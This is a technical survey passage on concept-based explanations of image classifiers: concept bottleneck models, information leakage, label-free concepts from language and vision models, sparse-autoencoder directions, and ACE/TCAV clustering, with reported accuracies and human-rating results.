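In October 2026 Saralajew and colleagues examined how much concepts contribute to the accuracy of bird models. In the original dataset, one crowd worker judged all the attributes of a photograph and rated how certain each judgement was. Koh and colleagues set concept labels for each species by majority vote. The two sets of labels agree on only about 82 percent of photograph-concept pairs. Counting only the judgements that workers called definite raises agreement to 84 percent, so workers' uncertainty is not the main cause of the disagreement.

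Some disagreements arise because a typical attribute of the species, such as its leg colour, isn't visible in a particular photograph. Others arise because the vote erases differences within a species, such as those between males and females. Workers also make mistakes. One recorded body and tail attributes for a photograph that shows only the bird's head.

Because of the vote, concept accuracy rewards a model for predicting what is typical of a species, whether or not it is visible in the photograph. A model that reported what the workers saw in each photograph would match the species-level concept labels about 82 percent of the time. The standard models in the audit matched about 95 percent, which they could do only by predicting typical features.

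The vote also reduced millions of judgements to 22,400 values, one for each of 112 attributes in 200 species. Every species has its own combination of values, so the full list identifies the species. This helps to explain why simulated corrections work so well on the birds. When Park and colleagues corrected every concept and reached 99.8 percent, they were in effect telling the model the species. A person looking at one photograph could not supply all of those values.

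To find out how much the visible concepts reveal, Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the per-image labels alone. The best one identified 37.5 percent of the birds. Guessing would give 0.5 percent, so the concepts are informative, but bottleneck models with the same 112 concepts reach 70 percent or more. A model could exceed 37.5 percent using only these concepts, because the workers' mistakes lower that figure and a network can detect shades of colour where a label records only yes or no. Still, the gap is large enough to need an explanation.

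### How information leaks through the scores

Leakage can produce such a gap. Suppose two species both have black wings, so the label is "yes" for both. A network that is also trained on species labels could give one a black-wing score of 0.95 and the other 0.80. A reader would take both scores as "yes", but the part of the model that predicts the species can use the difference to tell the birds apart.

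Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines leakage using mutual information. I(A; B) measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. If Cᵢ is the true value of a concept, Ĉᵢ is the model's representation of it, and Y is the correct answer, the concept leaks information about the answer when

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y).

A predicted concept, Ĉᵢ, leaks information about another concept, Cⱼ, when it carries more information about Cⱼ than the true label Cᵢ does, or I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ). *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and Harbron, 2025) introduces a score for each kind of leakage.

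Saralajew and colleagues first tested whether predictions use information missing from the concept scores. They used a concept embedding model, which shows the user one score per concept but represents each concept internally as a longer list of numbers. Trained on the per-image labels, it identified species with 67.5 percent accuracy. A simple classifier reached 52.2 percent when given only the displayed scores and 68.6 percent when given the hidden lists, so a user who read every score would miss part of what the prediction depended on. For an ordinary bottleneck model, the accuracy of the model and that of a classifier given its scores differed by only about one point.

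The scores can also carry information that a reader would not expect. To measure this, the researchers limited how much of each 224-pixel-wide photograph a score could depend on, then trained a simple classifier to predict the species from the scores.

| Area available to each score | Match with species-level concept labels | Species accuracy from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the photograph | 95.8% | 72% |
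| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

With 33-pixel patches, the scores predicted the species about as accurately as the workers' own labels did. Most of the accuracy above that level depended on seeing more of the bird or its surroundings than one patch shows. Some of this wider view is legitimate, because judging wing shape takes more than one small patch, and the networks also differed in other ways. Training on the species as well as the concepts had a clearer effect. It raised the 33-pixel model's species accuracy from 43 to 55 percent but lowered its concept accuracy from 90.4 to 70.6 percent.

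In a further test, the researchers blurred the body part that a concept refers to. If a model uses the wing to judge wing colour, blurring the wing should lower the score. In the concept embedding model, whose scores run from 0 to 1, the average drop was 0.034, and blurring a random place caused about half that drop. Yet the predicted species changed in 19 percent of cases, so the blur affected the prediction while leaving the explanation almost the same. The 33-pixel model responded more strongly, with an average drop of 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1, but it was far more sensitive to blurring the head than to blurring other parts.

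Training the 33-pixel model on the better, per-image labels partly corrected this. The patch it used was close to the right part for 46 percent of body concepts, up from 18 percent. For tails and legs, the patch was still in the right place in fewer than one case in ten. The retrained model's scores predicted the species only 25 percent of the time.

### The case for allowing some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that researchers should not try to remove all leakage. A list of concepts C is complete if, once the concepts are known, the image X adds almost no information about the answer Y, or I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0. Few real lists are complete. If a list of animal concepts omits scales, a model that uses only the list will struggle to recognise reptiles. To be accurate, a model must get the missing information from somewhere else.

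On this view, leakage is benign if the additional information covers what the concepts leave out and each concept keeps a separate component that a correction can change without erasing the rest. To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that measures the error in the answer after replacing all the predicted concepts with their true values. This penalises the model if it cannot make good use of corrections.

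The experiment used only 22 bird concepts. A strict bottleneck model identified 47.6 percent of the species. A second model, with a side channel of 500 unlabelled numbers computed from the image, identified 73.3 percent. Its concept predictions were almost as good, and it benefited more from corrections. For a typical species, the two models shared about four of their five most influential inputs, close to the number shared by two training runs of the strict model. Without the additional loss, the overlap fell to two, and several leaky models hardly responded to corrections.

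These results contradict the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless. The two explanations are still not equally faithful, because the second model's explanation omits 500 numbers that nobody can interpret. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation of an accurate model is more valuable than an explanation that uses the same concepts for a much less accurate one. That argument is persuasive for someone who wants to identify a bird, but the radiologist with the smudged x-ray has more reason to prefer the strict model. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that networks can learn misleading cues but regards this as a problem with neural networks in general. Saralajew and colleagues agree that some leakage is useful, but ask researchers to identify where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts.

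### Different labels, different explanations

Some post-hoc methods use concept labels to explain a model that was trained without them. They run the model on a separate labelled dataset and look for concepts that correlate with its predictions. Ramaswamy and colleagues used two datasets, ADE20k and Pascal, to explain the same network, which recognises 365 kinds of scene. The main concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but plaything and road with Pascal.

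The explanation of a prediction can change with the labelled dataset used to produce it. Dogs appear in 12 percent of the Pascal images and 0.5 percent of the ADE20k images, and "dog" was among the top concepts for a cornfield only with Pascal. When Ramaswamy and colleagues used each dataset to name what 123 of the network's internal units respond to, 60 units received very different names. They recommend using labelled images that resemble the model's training data, though few such datasets exist.

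It is also unclear whether models use the concepts at all. Explaining "bathroom" in terms of toilets and bathtubs suggests that the model recognises those objects first. But all five concepts in one explanation of "bathroom" were harder for a simple classifier to learn than "bathroom" itself. Bird concepts were also harder to learn than bird species, with median scores of 2.3 percent and 65.9 percent respectively on a measure of how well a classifier finds the right images. The models may well have relied on other cues, although these results do not prove that they ignored the concepts.

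Longer lists of concepts are also harder for people to use. In a study with 125 crowd workers, participants marked which concepts they saw in an image and then chose which of four scenes the model had predicted.

| Explanation | Concepts noticed | Correct guesses of the prediction | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
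| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example images, no concepts | not applicable | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

The concepts gave participants little advantage over a set of example images, and results varied widely between people. When asked how many concepts they would like, 82 percent chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6 percent chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest a limit of 32. The knee model uses ten concepts, but the bird model uses 112, far more than this limit. Specialists might manage longer lists in their own field, but the study did not test this.

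### Starting with 40 labelled images

If each label is expensive, a developer can try to make a few labels go further. Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts Worth Having*, start with 40 images on which an expert has labelled every concept. A network already trained on a large collection of images turns each picture into a list of numbers, arranged so that similar pictures have similar lists. For every concept, a statistical method called a Gaussian process then estimates the value for an unlabelled image from the labelled images near it. For two images whose lists are a distance d apart, the similarity is

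k = α² exp(−d² / 2ρ²),

where α and ρ are numbers that the method fits to the data. At a distance of ρ the similarity is 0.61α², and at 3ρ it is only 0.01α². An image far from every labelled example therefore gets an uncertain estimate.

The method uses this uncertainty to decide what to ask the expert next. In a dataset of faces with 39 concepts, labelling 60 more images in full would take 2,340 judgements. The method instead draws 95 images, which give 3,705 image-concept pairs, and asks about the 2,340 most uncertain pairs. It might skip "wearing a hat" where the answer seems clear and ask about "wavy hair". After five rounds, the expert has made as many judgements as labelling 340 images in full would take. For the bird dataset, that is about 38,000 judgements, or 7 percent of the training labels.

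The results below are F1 scores for the concepts, averaged so that rare values count as much as common ones. The last two columns use the same pretrained network, CLIP.

| Dataset (share of labels used) | Ordinary bottleneck, all labels | Ordinary bottleneck, few labels | New method, uncertain concepts | New method, random images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured shapes (0.7%) | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
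| Faces (1.4%) | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Skin lesions (4.8%) | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Birds (7.0%) | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

The method recovered much of the quality of full labelling, and its predicted probabilities were much closer to how often the concepts were present. However, choosing the most uncertain concepts added only 0.01 to 0.03 over labelling random images. With a second pretrained network, DINO, random choice did equally well on the birds and better on the skin lesions, and a simple linear classifier matched the method on the faces and lesions. Most of the reduction in labelling therefore seems to come from the pretrained network. Labelling the uncertain pairs may also take longer than one would expect from their number, because the expert has to open as many as 95 images instead of 60.

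The bird result is especially hard to interpret because the labels may have been the usual species-level ones. If so, a method that copies values between similar birds could score well without examining the relevant body part. Debole and colleagues could also check their estimates against thousands of fully labelled test images. A hospital starting with 40 labelled x-rays would need to label more to find out whether its estimates were right.

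## Concepts named and labelled by language and vision models

Labelling the concepts in even 40 images takes an expert, and someone must first list the concepts. Large pretrained models can do both jobs. A language model can list the visual features of a lemon, and an image-text model can estimate how well the phrase "yellow colour" fits a photograph. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, combined the two in a concept bottleneck model that needs no human concept labels. People still supply the correct answer for each training image, such as "lemon".

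### From a class name to a concept score

The researchers gave GPT-3, a language model, the name of each class and asked for the features that matter most in recognising it, the things usually seen around it and the broader categories it belongs to. For "scuba diver", the answers included a wet suit, flippers and a diving tank. Five filters then shortened the list of concepts, from 177 to 142 in one run on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles.

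| Reason for removal | Number removed | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Longer than 30 characters | 3 | "feline features (e.g., whiskers, ears)" |
| Too similar to a class name | 10 | "a cat", "cars" |
| Too similar to another concept | 10 | "the ocean", because "the sea" was on the list |
| Apparently missing from the training images | 7 | "a mechanic", "legs" |
| Poorly learned by the network | 5 | "a coffee mug", "a wheel" |

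The filters make explanations less circular. Without them, the three concepts with the most weight for "automobile" were "cars", "car" and "a car". But the filters do not test whether a concept is true of a class. One filter removed "legs" although six of the ten classes are animals, probably because the image-text model gives low scores to small, blurry pictures.

That image-text model is CLIP, which turns both images and phrases into lists of numbers and gives similar lists to an image and a phrase that match. For every training image xᵢ and concept phrase tⱼ, CLIP supplies the score

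Pᵢⱼ = E_I(xᵢ) · E_T(tⱼ),

where E_I and E_T are its image and text parts. These scores replace the human labels. The bottleneck itself sits on top of an existing image network, which turns image x into a list of internal numbers a(x). Training finds a table of weights W so that each concept score in W·a(x) rises and falls with CLIP's score for the same phrase. If q holds one concept's scores for all the training images and p holds CLIP's, both rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, training maximises

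sim = (q³ · p³) / (‖q³‖ ‖p³‖),

with each number cubed separately. Cubing gives most of the influence to the images that match best. An image three standard deviations above the average becomes 27, while an image one standard deviation above it stays at 1. The last filter removes any concept whose similarity is below 0.45 on images held back from training.

A final layer predicts the class from a weighted sum of the concept scores. The training penalty sets most weights to zero, leaving 25 to 35 concepts per class. Each concept's contribution to a prediction is its score times its weight, so a reader can see, for example, that "a red head" contributed most to the prediction "red-headed woodpecker".

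People can change the concept scores, as in an ordinary bottleneck. In one ImageNet photograph of a strainer, the model gave "a hat" a score of 2.70 and predicted a type of bonnet. Setting the score to 0 changed the prediction to "strainer". Because the scores are rescaled, 0 means that the image matches "a hat" about as well as the average training image does, not that the image contains no hat.

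### Accuracy and specialised images

Earlier concept bottleneck models needed a dataset labelled with concepts, which limited their size. Without such a dataset, Oikarinen and colleagues built a bottleneck model for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, in at most 20 hours on a single graphics processor.

| Images | Classes | Concepts | Label-free bottleneck | Ordinary network |
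|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 128 | 86.4% | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 824 | 65.1% | 70.1% |
| Birds | 200 | 211 | 74.3% | 76.7% |
| Scenes (Places365) | 365 | 2,202 | 43.7% | 48.6% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 4,505 | 72.0% | 76.1% |

The losses are between two and five percentage points, and part of the ImageNet loss comes from limiting the number of concepts per class. An ordinary network with the same limit on its final layer reached 74.4 percent on ImageNet.

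The bird model's high accuracy is weak evidence that its concept scores mean what their names suggest. The model matches the accuracy of many bottlenecks trained on human labels, but its underlying network had already learned to identify the 200 species, so its activations held a lot of information about the species before any concepts were added. When the researchers asked GPT-3 for a new list of ImageNet concepts, accuracy barely changed, from 71.95 to 71.89 percent, but the concepts cited for the same photograph could be quite different.

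Oikarinen and colleagues caution that the method works best on the kinds of images that CLIP handles well, and may do worse on small datasets that require specialist knowledge, such as medical ones. If concept labels exist for such data, they recommend a method that uses them. They also think machine-written concept lists are best used together with a human expert, since GPT-3 can omit important concepts.

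Later tests on skin lesions support the warning. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, found that language models often proposed skin concepts that no photograph can show, such as "warm to the touch", or that were missing from the data, such as "medical report". A label-free model classified one photograph of a melanoma as a vascular lesion, mainly because of low scores for "dryness or scaling" and "hair follicles". A dermatologist would learn from this explanation that the model was unreliable, but would struggle to say which score to correct.

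### What human raters found

Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, used a similar design and paid people to judge the concepts. GPT-3 wrote 500 sentences about each class. Software cut these into short phrases and chose 50 per class, favouring those that matched few classes and together covered varied aspects of each class. The method used CLIP's score for how well a phrase matched an image directly as the concept score.

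The method was most useful when labelled images were scarce. With one training image per class, it averaged 63.4 percent accuracy over 11 datasets, compared with 51.7 percent for a simple classifier that used CLIP's internal representations of the images. With all the training images, the simple classifier was slightly more accurate, at 87.4 percent compared with 85.7 percent for the method.

Crowd workers rated the five concepts with the most weight for each of 20 classes per dataset. For each concept, they saw ten relevant images mixed with two random ones from other classes, included to catch careless answers, and selected the images that the concept described. "Factuality" is the share selected from ten images of the class, so it measures whether the concept is true of that class. "Groundability" is the share selected from the ten images that CLIP scored highest for the concept, so it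 measures whether CLIP and people understand the concept alike.

| Measure, averaged over 11 datasets | Chosen concepts | Concepts picked at random from the same phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 24.0% | 22.8% |
| Groundability | 14.1% | 22.5% |
| Not visual | 4.8% | 5.6% |
| Nonsensical | 8.0% | 9.6% |
| Contains unknown words | 10.2% | 10.5% |

Yang and colleagues describe their concepts as largely understandable, visual and factual. The low rates of invalid phrases support the first two claims, but the factuality score does not support the third. On average, a phrase described fewer than three of ten images of its own class, and fewer than two of the ten images that CLIP ranked as its best matches, a measure called groundability. Some low scores are unavoidable, since a true phrase need not be visible in every photograph and some datasets have tiny images, but this does not explain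 why randomly selected phrases scored higher on groundability than those chosen by the researchers' method. The researchers suggest that their method favours more specific phrases, which are harder for CLIP to match.

Some concepts were wrong. One of the three concepts with the most weight for "horse" was a "large bed in the back for carrying cargo", which describes a pickup truck. The list for frogs included two short, sharp horns. GPT-3 described birds when first asked about the bird of paradise flower, so the researchers added the word "flower" to such requests.

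These mistakes would not have shown up in the accuracy figures. On ImageNet, accuracy was 84.0 percent with GPT-3's phrases and 84.1 percent with phrases from Wikipedia, even though raters considered the Wikipedia phrases less factual and less well matched to the images.

The ratings cost $2,100 and involved 477 people, who earned an average of $14.50 an hour. The ratings covered 100 concepts per dataset, while the full ImageNet bottleneck has 50,000.

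Oikarinen and colleagues later had people rate all 4,505 concepts in their ImageNet model. Three crowd workers judged whether each concept's name fitted the ten photographs that scored highest for it. They said it did in 76.4 percent of ratings, compared with 65.2 percent for names that software had given to the units of an ordinary network. Four of the researchers rated a sample without knowing which model each name came from, and were somewhat stricter than the workers about both sets of names.

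These results are much better than those for *Language in a Bottle*, but the tasks differ, and a worker who judges ten images together may overlook one or two that don't fit. The scores should also be most reliable on the images the study examined, because cubing makes training concentrate on the best matches. The study did not test whether a low score means the concept is absent.

### Finding directions in the network before naming them

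A language model writes its list of concepts without information about what the image network has learned, so some concepts may be impossible to predict from the network's internal numbers, and others may be useless for the task. De Santis and colleagues reversed the order in March 2026. They first looked for patterns that the network already used, then had a model name them.

The patterns are hard to find because one internal number often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate them. It is a small network that rewrites each list of internal numbers as a sum of a few fixed patterns, called directions, chosen from a large stock. For an image with internal numbers a, it computes

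h = ReLU(W_Eᵀ(a − b_D) + b_E) and â = W_Dᵀh + b_D,

where the W and b terms are adjustable numbers and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each entry in h gives the strength of one direction in the image, and â is the reconstruction. Training minimises

‖a − â‖² + λ‖h‖₁,

summed over the images. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises the total strength of the directions, so most entries in h become zero. In the bird network, an average of about 8 of 512 directions were active in an image. The original classifier kept 98 percent of its accuracy when it used the reconstructions.

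The researchers discarded directions that were almost never active. For each remaining direction, they gave GPT-4.1, which accepts both text and images, twenty photographs. Ten showed the direction strongly active, with the relevant areas highlighted, and ten showed it inactive. GPT-4.1 then proposed a name, such as "black mask across eyes". After merging near-duplicates, the researchers had 278 concepts for birds, 73 for skin lesions and 2,648 for ImageNet.

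A name is only a guess about what a direction represents, so they trained a new layer as the bottleneck instead of using h itself. They had GPT-4.1 label up to 1,000 images per concept as "present" or "absent", in grids of 25, and trained the layer to predict those labels. The resulting score depends on how GPT-4.1 applied the name, even if the original direction represented something slightly different.

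To compare models fairly, De Santis and colleagues limited the number of concepts behind a prediction. They ranked the concepts by the size of their contributions and counted how many it took to reach 95 percent of the total. If the contributions were 4, 3, 1.5, 1, 0.3 and 0.2, for example, the count would be four. The results below are for an average of five concepts per prediction.

| Images | Label-free bottleneck | Bottleneck from learned directions | Original network |
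|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 58.1% | 73.7% | 76.7% |
| Skin lesions | 61.4% | 72.8% | 79.4% |
| ImageNet | 62.2% | 72.2% | 76.2% |

The label-free model therefore needs long explanations to reach the accuracy its developers reported. The new method does much better with short explanations, though it still loses more than six percentage points of accuracy on skin lesions.

Naming a concept cost about 2 cents and labelling its images 14 cents, so the labels for all 2,648 ImageNet concepts cost about $370. A single model judgement cost roughly a hundredth of a cent, while a human judgement would cost about half a cent at the speed and pay of the crowd workers described earlier.

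On 293 bird attributes, GPT-4.1 agreed with crowd workers' labels 65.9 percent of the time when given only the attribute's name, and 69.5 percent when also given example images. Showing it one photograph at a time raised agreement to 74.0 percent, but would have raised the cost of labelling ImageNet to $9,250. The workers also made many mistakes, so some of the disagreements are probably their errors rather than GPT-4.1's.

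Replacing GPT-4.1 with an open model, InternVL3.5, lowered the ImageNet bottleneck's accuracy from 72.2 to 56.8 percent. InternVL3.5 produced more generic names, and only 1,768 remained after merging. De Santis and colleagues expect stronger models to improve the labels.

Concepts with nonsense names can still support accurate predictions. The researchers replaced the bird concepts with random phrases such as "bird pizza" and had GPT-4.1 label images for these phrases. The real names gave better accuracy when explanations used about five concepts, but the random phrases did about as well with ten or more, which the researchers attribute to leakage.

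### Choosing a small set from an unlabelled pool

Thousands of concepts are too many for anyone to check carefully. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, October 2026) starts from a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 unnamed directions and keeps only those a task needs. No person or model labels the concepts.

The selection copies an ordinary classifier, called the teacher. In each round, the method fits the teacher's outputs as well as it can with the directions chosen so far. The part it cannot reproduce is the residual, R. It then examines the images with the largest residuals and finds areas that influence the teacher but not the current bottleneck. Directions that are active in those areas become candidates, and each receives the score

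sⱼ = ‖cⱼᵀR‖ / ‖cⱼ‖,

where cⱼ lists the strength of direction j in every image. A high score means that the direction varies with what the bottleneck still gets wrong. The method adds the best candidate and repeats until the bottleneck is about as accurate as the teacher or stops improving.

| Task | Concepts kept | Accuracy compared with the teacher, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 easily distinguished objects | 34 | +0.3 |
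| 10 dog breeds | 37 | −1.8 |
| 15 vehicles and machines | 110 | +0.3 |
| 20 animals and machines | 76 | −0.3 |
| 102 flowers | 166 | +1.1 |
| 7 kinds of skin lesion | 447 | −2.2 |

Individual predictions can use even fewer concepts. The final layer learns to predict from the first few concepts selected, so it can stop once its confidence is high enough. Two active concepts were enough to identify a gorilla with 90 percent confidence, while one photograph of a polar bear needed 14 to reach 95 percent. The approach also worked on text, where it classified news articles by topic with 90 percent accuracy using about 94 concepts.

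Skin lesions were again the hardest case. The bottleneck was 12.4 points less accurate than its teacher when it used directions learned only from general photographs. Adapting the autoencoder to skin images reduced the gap to 2.2 points, but the model then needed 447 concepts, many of them vague.

In the last step, an automated agent names the directions. It can generate or edit images to test, for instance, whether a direction responds to colour or to shape, which would be impractical for 8,192 directions but is feasible for a few dozen. The names can still be wrong. The agent named one direction "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", but several of the images that activated it most strongly seem to show a chainsaw handle. This did not affect the predictions, because the model never uses the names, but a reader would be told that a fuel nozzle had helped to identify a chainsaw.

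Stammer and colleagues also point out that a bottleneck built to match its teacher will copy the teacher's flaws. If the teacher identifies a disease from a ruler in the photograph, the selection will favour a direction that represents rulers. A correct name for that direction would make the mistake easy to spot, which is one reason they want people to check the names before anyone relies on the model for important decisions.

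### Testing whether a score depends on the right region

Even when a concept's name fits the image, its score can come from the wrong part of the image. Suppose a label-free model gives a woodpecker a high score for "a red head". CLIP scores the whole photograph, so training does not require the network to use the head. The network could recognise the species from the wings and give the same score.

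A deletion test, like the blurring tests described earlier for bird models trained on human labels, can distinguish these cases. If covering the head lowers the "red head" score no more than covering an area of the same size elsewhere, the score does not depend much on the head.

The percentage of a CLIP score that remains after deletion can mislead because CLIP's raw scores occupy a narrow range. Oikarinen and colleagues, for example, kept a concept if its five highest-scoring images averaged only about 0.25 to 0.28. Suppose the woodpecker scores 0.28 for "a red head" and birds without red heads score 0.20. If covering the head removes all the evidence, the score should fall to 0.20, so 71 percent of the original score would remain even though the deletion worked perfectly. The fall has to be compared with the difference in score between images that have the concept and images that lack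 it.

Developers can also build a model whose concept scores come from particular parts of the image. *SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) adds a layer that maps where in the image the model detects each concept. The model computes the concept scores from these maps, and a weighted sum of the maps shows which areas support the predicted class. An additional penalty encourages the model to assign each location to only a few concepts.

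The researchers tested the maps on photographs in which people had outlined 18 attributes, such as horns. About 45 percent of the area that the model highlighted lay on the right attribute, compared with 39 percent for a competing model based on CLIP and 22 percent or less for two versions of an older design. Wrong class predictions also lower these figures. On a stricter measure, which also penalises a map for missing part of the attribute, the CLIP-based model scored slightly higher, at 17 percent against 16 percent.

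A retention test on the birds kept the highlighted areas and masked the rest. The probability of the predicted species fell by an average of 4.2 percent with the new model's concept maps and by 6.8 and 7.9 percent with those of the two rival models. The test measures the effect on the species prediction, so it does not show whether a particular concept score depends on the right body part. The comparison may also favour the new model, because the rival models' maps came from a separate post-hoc method that may have represented those models poorly.

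Zhang and colleagues' model locates the evidence better, but they trained it on human concept labels, which label-free methods do not need. *AnyBottle* does not need them either, and it can also show where a direction is most active because it takes each concept's value from a single patch of the image. However, the network has already mixed information between patches by then, so the evidence may come from outside the highlighted patch.

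### The work of checking names

Checking a concept's name takes much less work than labelling every image. At 5 cents a rating, three ratings for each of the 4,505 concepts in the label-free ImageNet model cost about $676. Crowd workers could do the checking because most people can recognise a steering wheel or a citrus fruit.

For the skin lesions, a dermatologist would have to check the concept names. Viewing ten images for each of *AnyBottle*'s 447 concepts would take 4,470 judgements, compared with about 155,000 values for the hand-labelled skin dataset described earlier. The dermatologist could reject names that do not fit, but could not tell from the ten highest-scoring images how often the model misses a sign that is present. Measuring this requires human labels on a sample of other images, including some with low scores.

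## Concepts found by clustering image segments

A developer can also find concepts by starting from pieces of the images instead of words. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) presents ACE, a post-hoc method that "automatically groups input features into high-level concepts". Nobody labels the concepts or lists them in advance. The input features are pixels, which a developer cannot group once for all images, as they could the columns of a table, because a wheel covers different pixels in every photograph. ACE therefore groups pixels within each photograph and then looks for similar groups across photographs.

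### From photographs to clusters

ACE explains one class at a time. Ghorbani and colleagues applied it to 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes that a network called Inception-V3 recognises. For the class "police van", the steps are:

1. Take 50 training photographs of police vans.
2. Cut each photograph into 15 segments, then separately into 50 and into 80. The large segments can capture whole objects, and the small ones parts and textures.
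3. Resize each segment to the size the network expects and fill the empty area around it with grey.
4. Run every segment through the network and record the activity in one late layer. Segments that produce similar activity count as similar.
5. Sort the segments into 25 clusters and keep only the 40 segments nearest the centre of each.
6. Drop the rare clusters, such as one made of grass from a single photograph.
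7. Score the effect of each remaining cluster on the prediction "police van".

Police logos and tyres scored high for the police van class, but the asphalt under the van did not. For basketball, the most important cluster was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues checked 50 training photographs of basketball and found a jersey in 48 of them.

A cluster has no name, so the reader has to work out what its example segments have in common. With up to 25 clusters per class, 100 classes produce at most 2,500 clusters to interpret, which requires far fewer judgements than labelling images. The examples are also more specific than a name such as "regularity", because they show a particular appearance, such as black and white stripes. But the score describes the class as a whole and does not explain why the network classified a particular photograph as it did.

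### Scoring a cluster with a concept activation vector

The score comes from TCAV, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) designed for user-chosen concepts in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To test whether stripes matter to a prediction of "zebra", a user collects pictures of striped things, sometimes as few as 30, and a set of random pictures. A simple classifier learns to separate the network's activity for the two sets. The concept activation vector, v, is at right angles to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped pictures. ACE uses the segments in a cluster in place of the user's pictures.

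Let f(x) be the layer's activity for image x, and let hₖ be the rest of the network, which turns that activity into a score for class k. The sensitivity of the class to the concept is

S(x) = ∇hₖ(f(x)) · v,

the rate at which the class score changes as the activity moves a tiny step along v. In a layer with only two numbers, suppose the gradient ∇hₖ is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8). Then S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S is positive. If 45 of 50 zebra photographs have a positive S, the score is 0.9, whether the effect on each is large or barely measurable.

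Even a random set of pictures yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random pictures each time. They reject a concept unless its average score differs significantly from 0.5.

The TCAV paper also tested the method on networks whose use of a concept could be measured. Four networks were trained on pictures of zebras, taxis and cucumbers with captions printed on them, some of which were wrong. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions showed how much it relied on the captions, and the TCAV scores closely matched these results. When 50 crowd workers tried to judge this reliance from saliency maps, they were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

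The vector is still an estimate that depends on which random pictures the user samples and on randomness in training the classifier (*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, 2025). According to *Explaining Explainability* (2024), a concept's vector can also be inconsistent between layers, mix the concept with another, or depend on where the concept appears in the image.

### What people saw in the clusters

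Ghorbani and colleagues ran two experiments with 30 participants each. In the first, participants saw six image segments and picked the one that did not belong. They were right on 99 percent of the questions that used ACE's clusters and 97 percent of those that used concepts labelled by people. In the second, participants compared four segments from one cluster with four random segments from the same class, and chose the cluster as more meaningful 95.6 percent of the time.

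Participants also described their choice in one word, and on average 56 percent gave the most common word or a synonym. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head", so they disagreed partly about how much of the picture the word should cover. This matters for an explanation because a network that responds to faces may behave differently from one that responds to people.

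Both experiments were fairly easy, since participants only had to tell a cluster from unrelated segments. In a later study, *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) highlighted one region of a new photograph and asked 41 people which of five clusters from the same class it belonged to. With ACE's clusters, participants were right 43 percent of the time, and they considered only 46 percent of the clusters recognisable.

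### Adding and removing the segments

To check the importance scores, Ghorbani and colleagues divided 1,000 new photographs into segments and matched each segment to its most similar cluster. They then removed the matching segments, starting with the most important cluster. With five clusters removed, the network misclassified more than 80 percent of the photographs it had previously got right. When they started without the segments and added them back, five clusters were enough to reach about 80 percent of the original accuracy. For comparison, they also removed and added clusters in random and reversed orders.

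Another test used collages made by pasting segments from a class's four most important clusters at random positions on a blank image. The network classified more than 80 percent of the collages correctly for 20 of the 100 classes, and more than 40 percent for over half the classes. Random guessing would be right 0.1 percent of the time. The network could recognize a zebra from a patch of its skin, without legs or a head in the right place.

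When Grobrügge and colleagues repeated the adding test on ten classes with a different network, ACE did much worse. Adding its clusters in order of importance worked little better than adding them at random. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because the set-ups also differed in other ways. For example, Grobrügge and colleagues added only concepts that appeared in at least 75 percent of the images. Still, the results show that ACE's success in the first test may not carry over to other networks and settings.

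### Where the explanation departs from the network

Real photographs do not show a lone wheel, enlarged and surrounded by grey, so the network's activity for such a segment may partly reflect the grey, the outline or the stretching. Grobrügge and colleagues note that fill colours are often not neutral and that resizing removes information about scale. In one of ACE's clusters, some car windows were twice as large as others before resizing, so the cluster could not show whether the network used window size to tell a van from a car.

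ACE also discards most of its segments. Fifty photographs give about 7,250 segments, of which ACE keeps at most 1,000, in 25 clusters of up to 40. The proportion of information lost is smaller than the proportion of segments discarded, because the three sets of segments cover the same pixels, but ACE does not measure this loss. A feature that appears in only a few photographs can determine the prediction for those photographs and still be missing from the explanation.

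The TCAV score adds another approximation because it measures the slope at one point. If a network is already certain that a photograph shows a van, a little more "wheel" might slightly lower the van score. S would then be negative, even though removing the wheels might change the prediction completely.

*FACE* (2025) argues that the concepts found by ACE and two of its successors, ICE and CRAFT, can look sensible but misrepresent how the network reaches its predictions. To avoid this, it uses the network's own predictions to guide the search for concepts.

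### Rebuilding the prediction from the explanation

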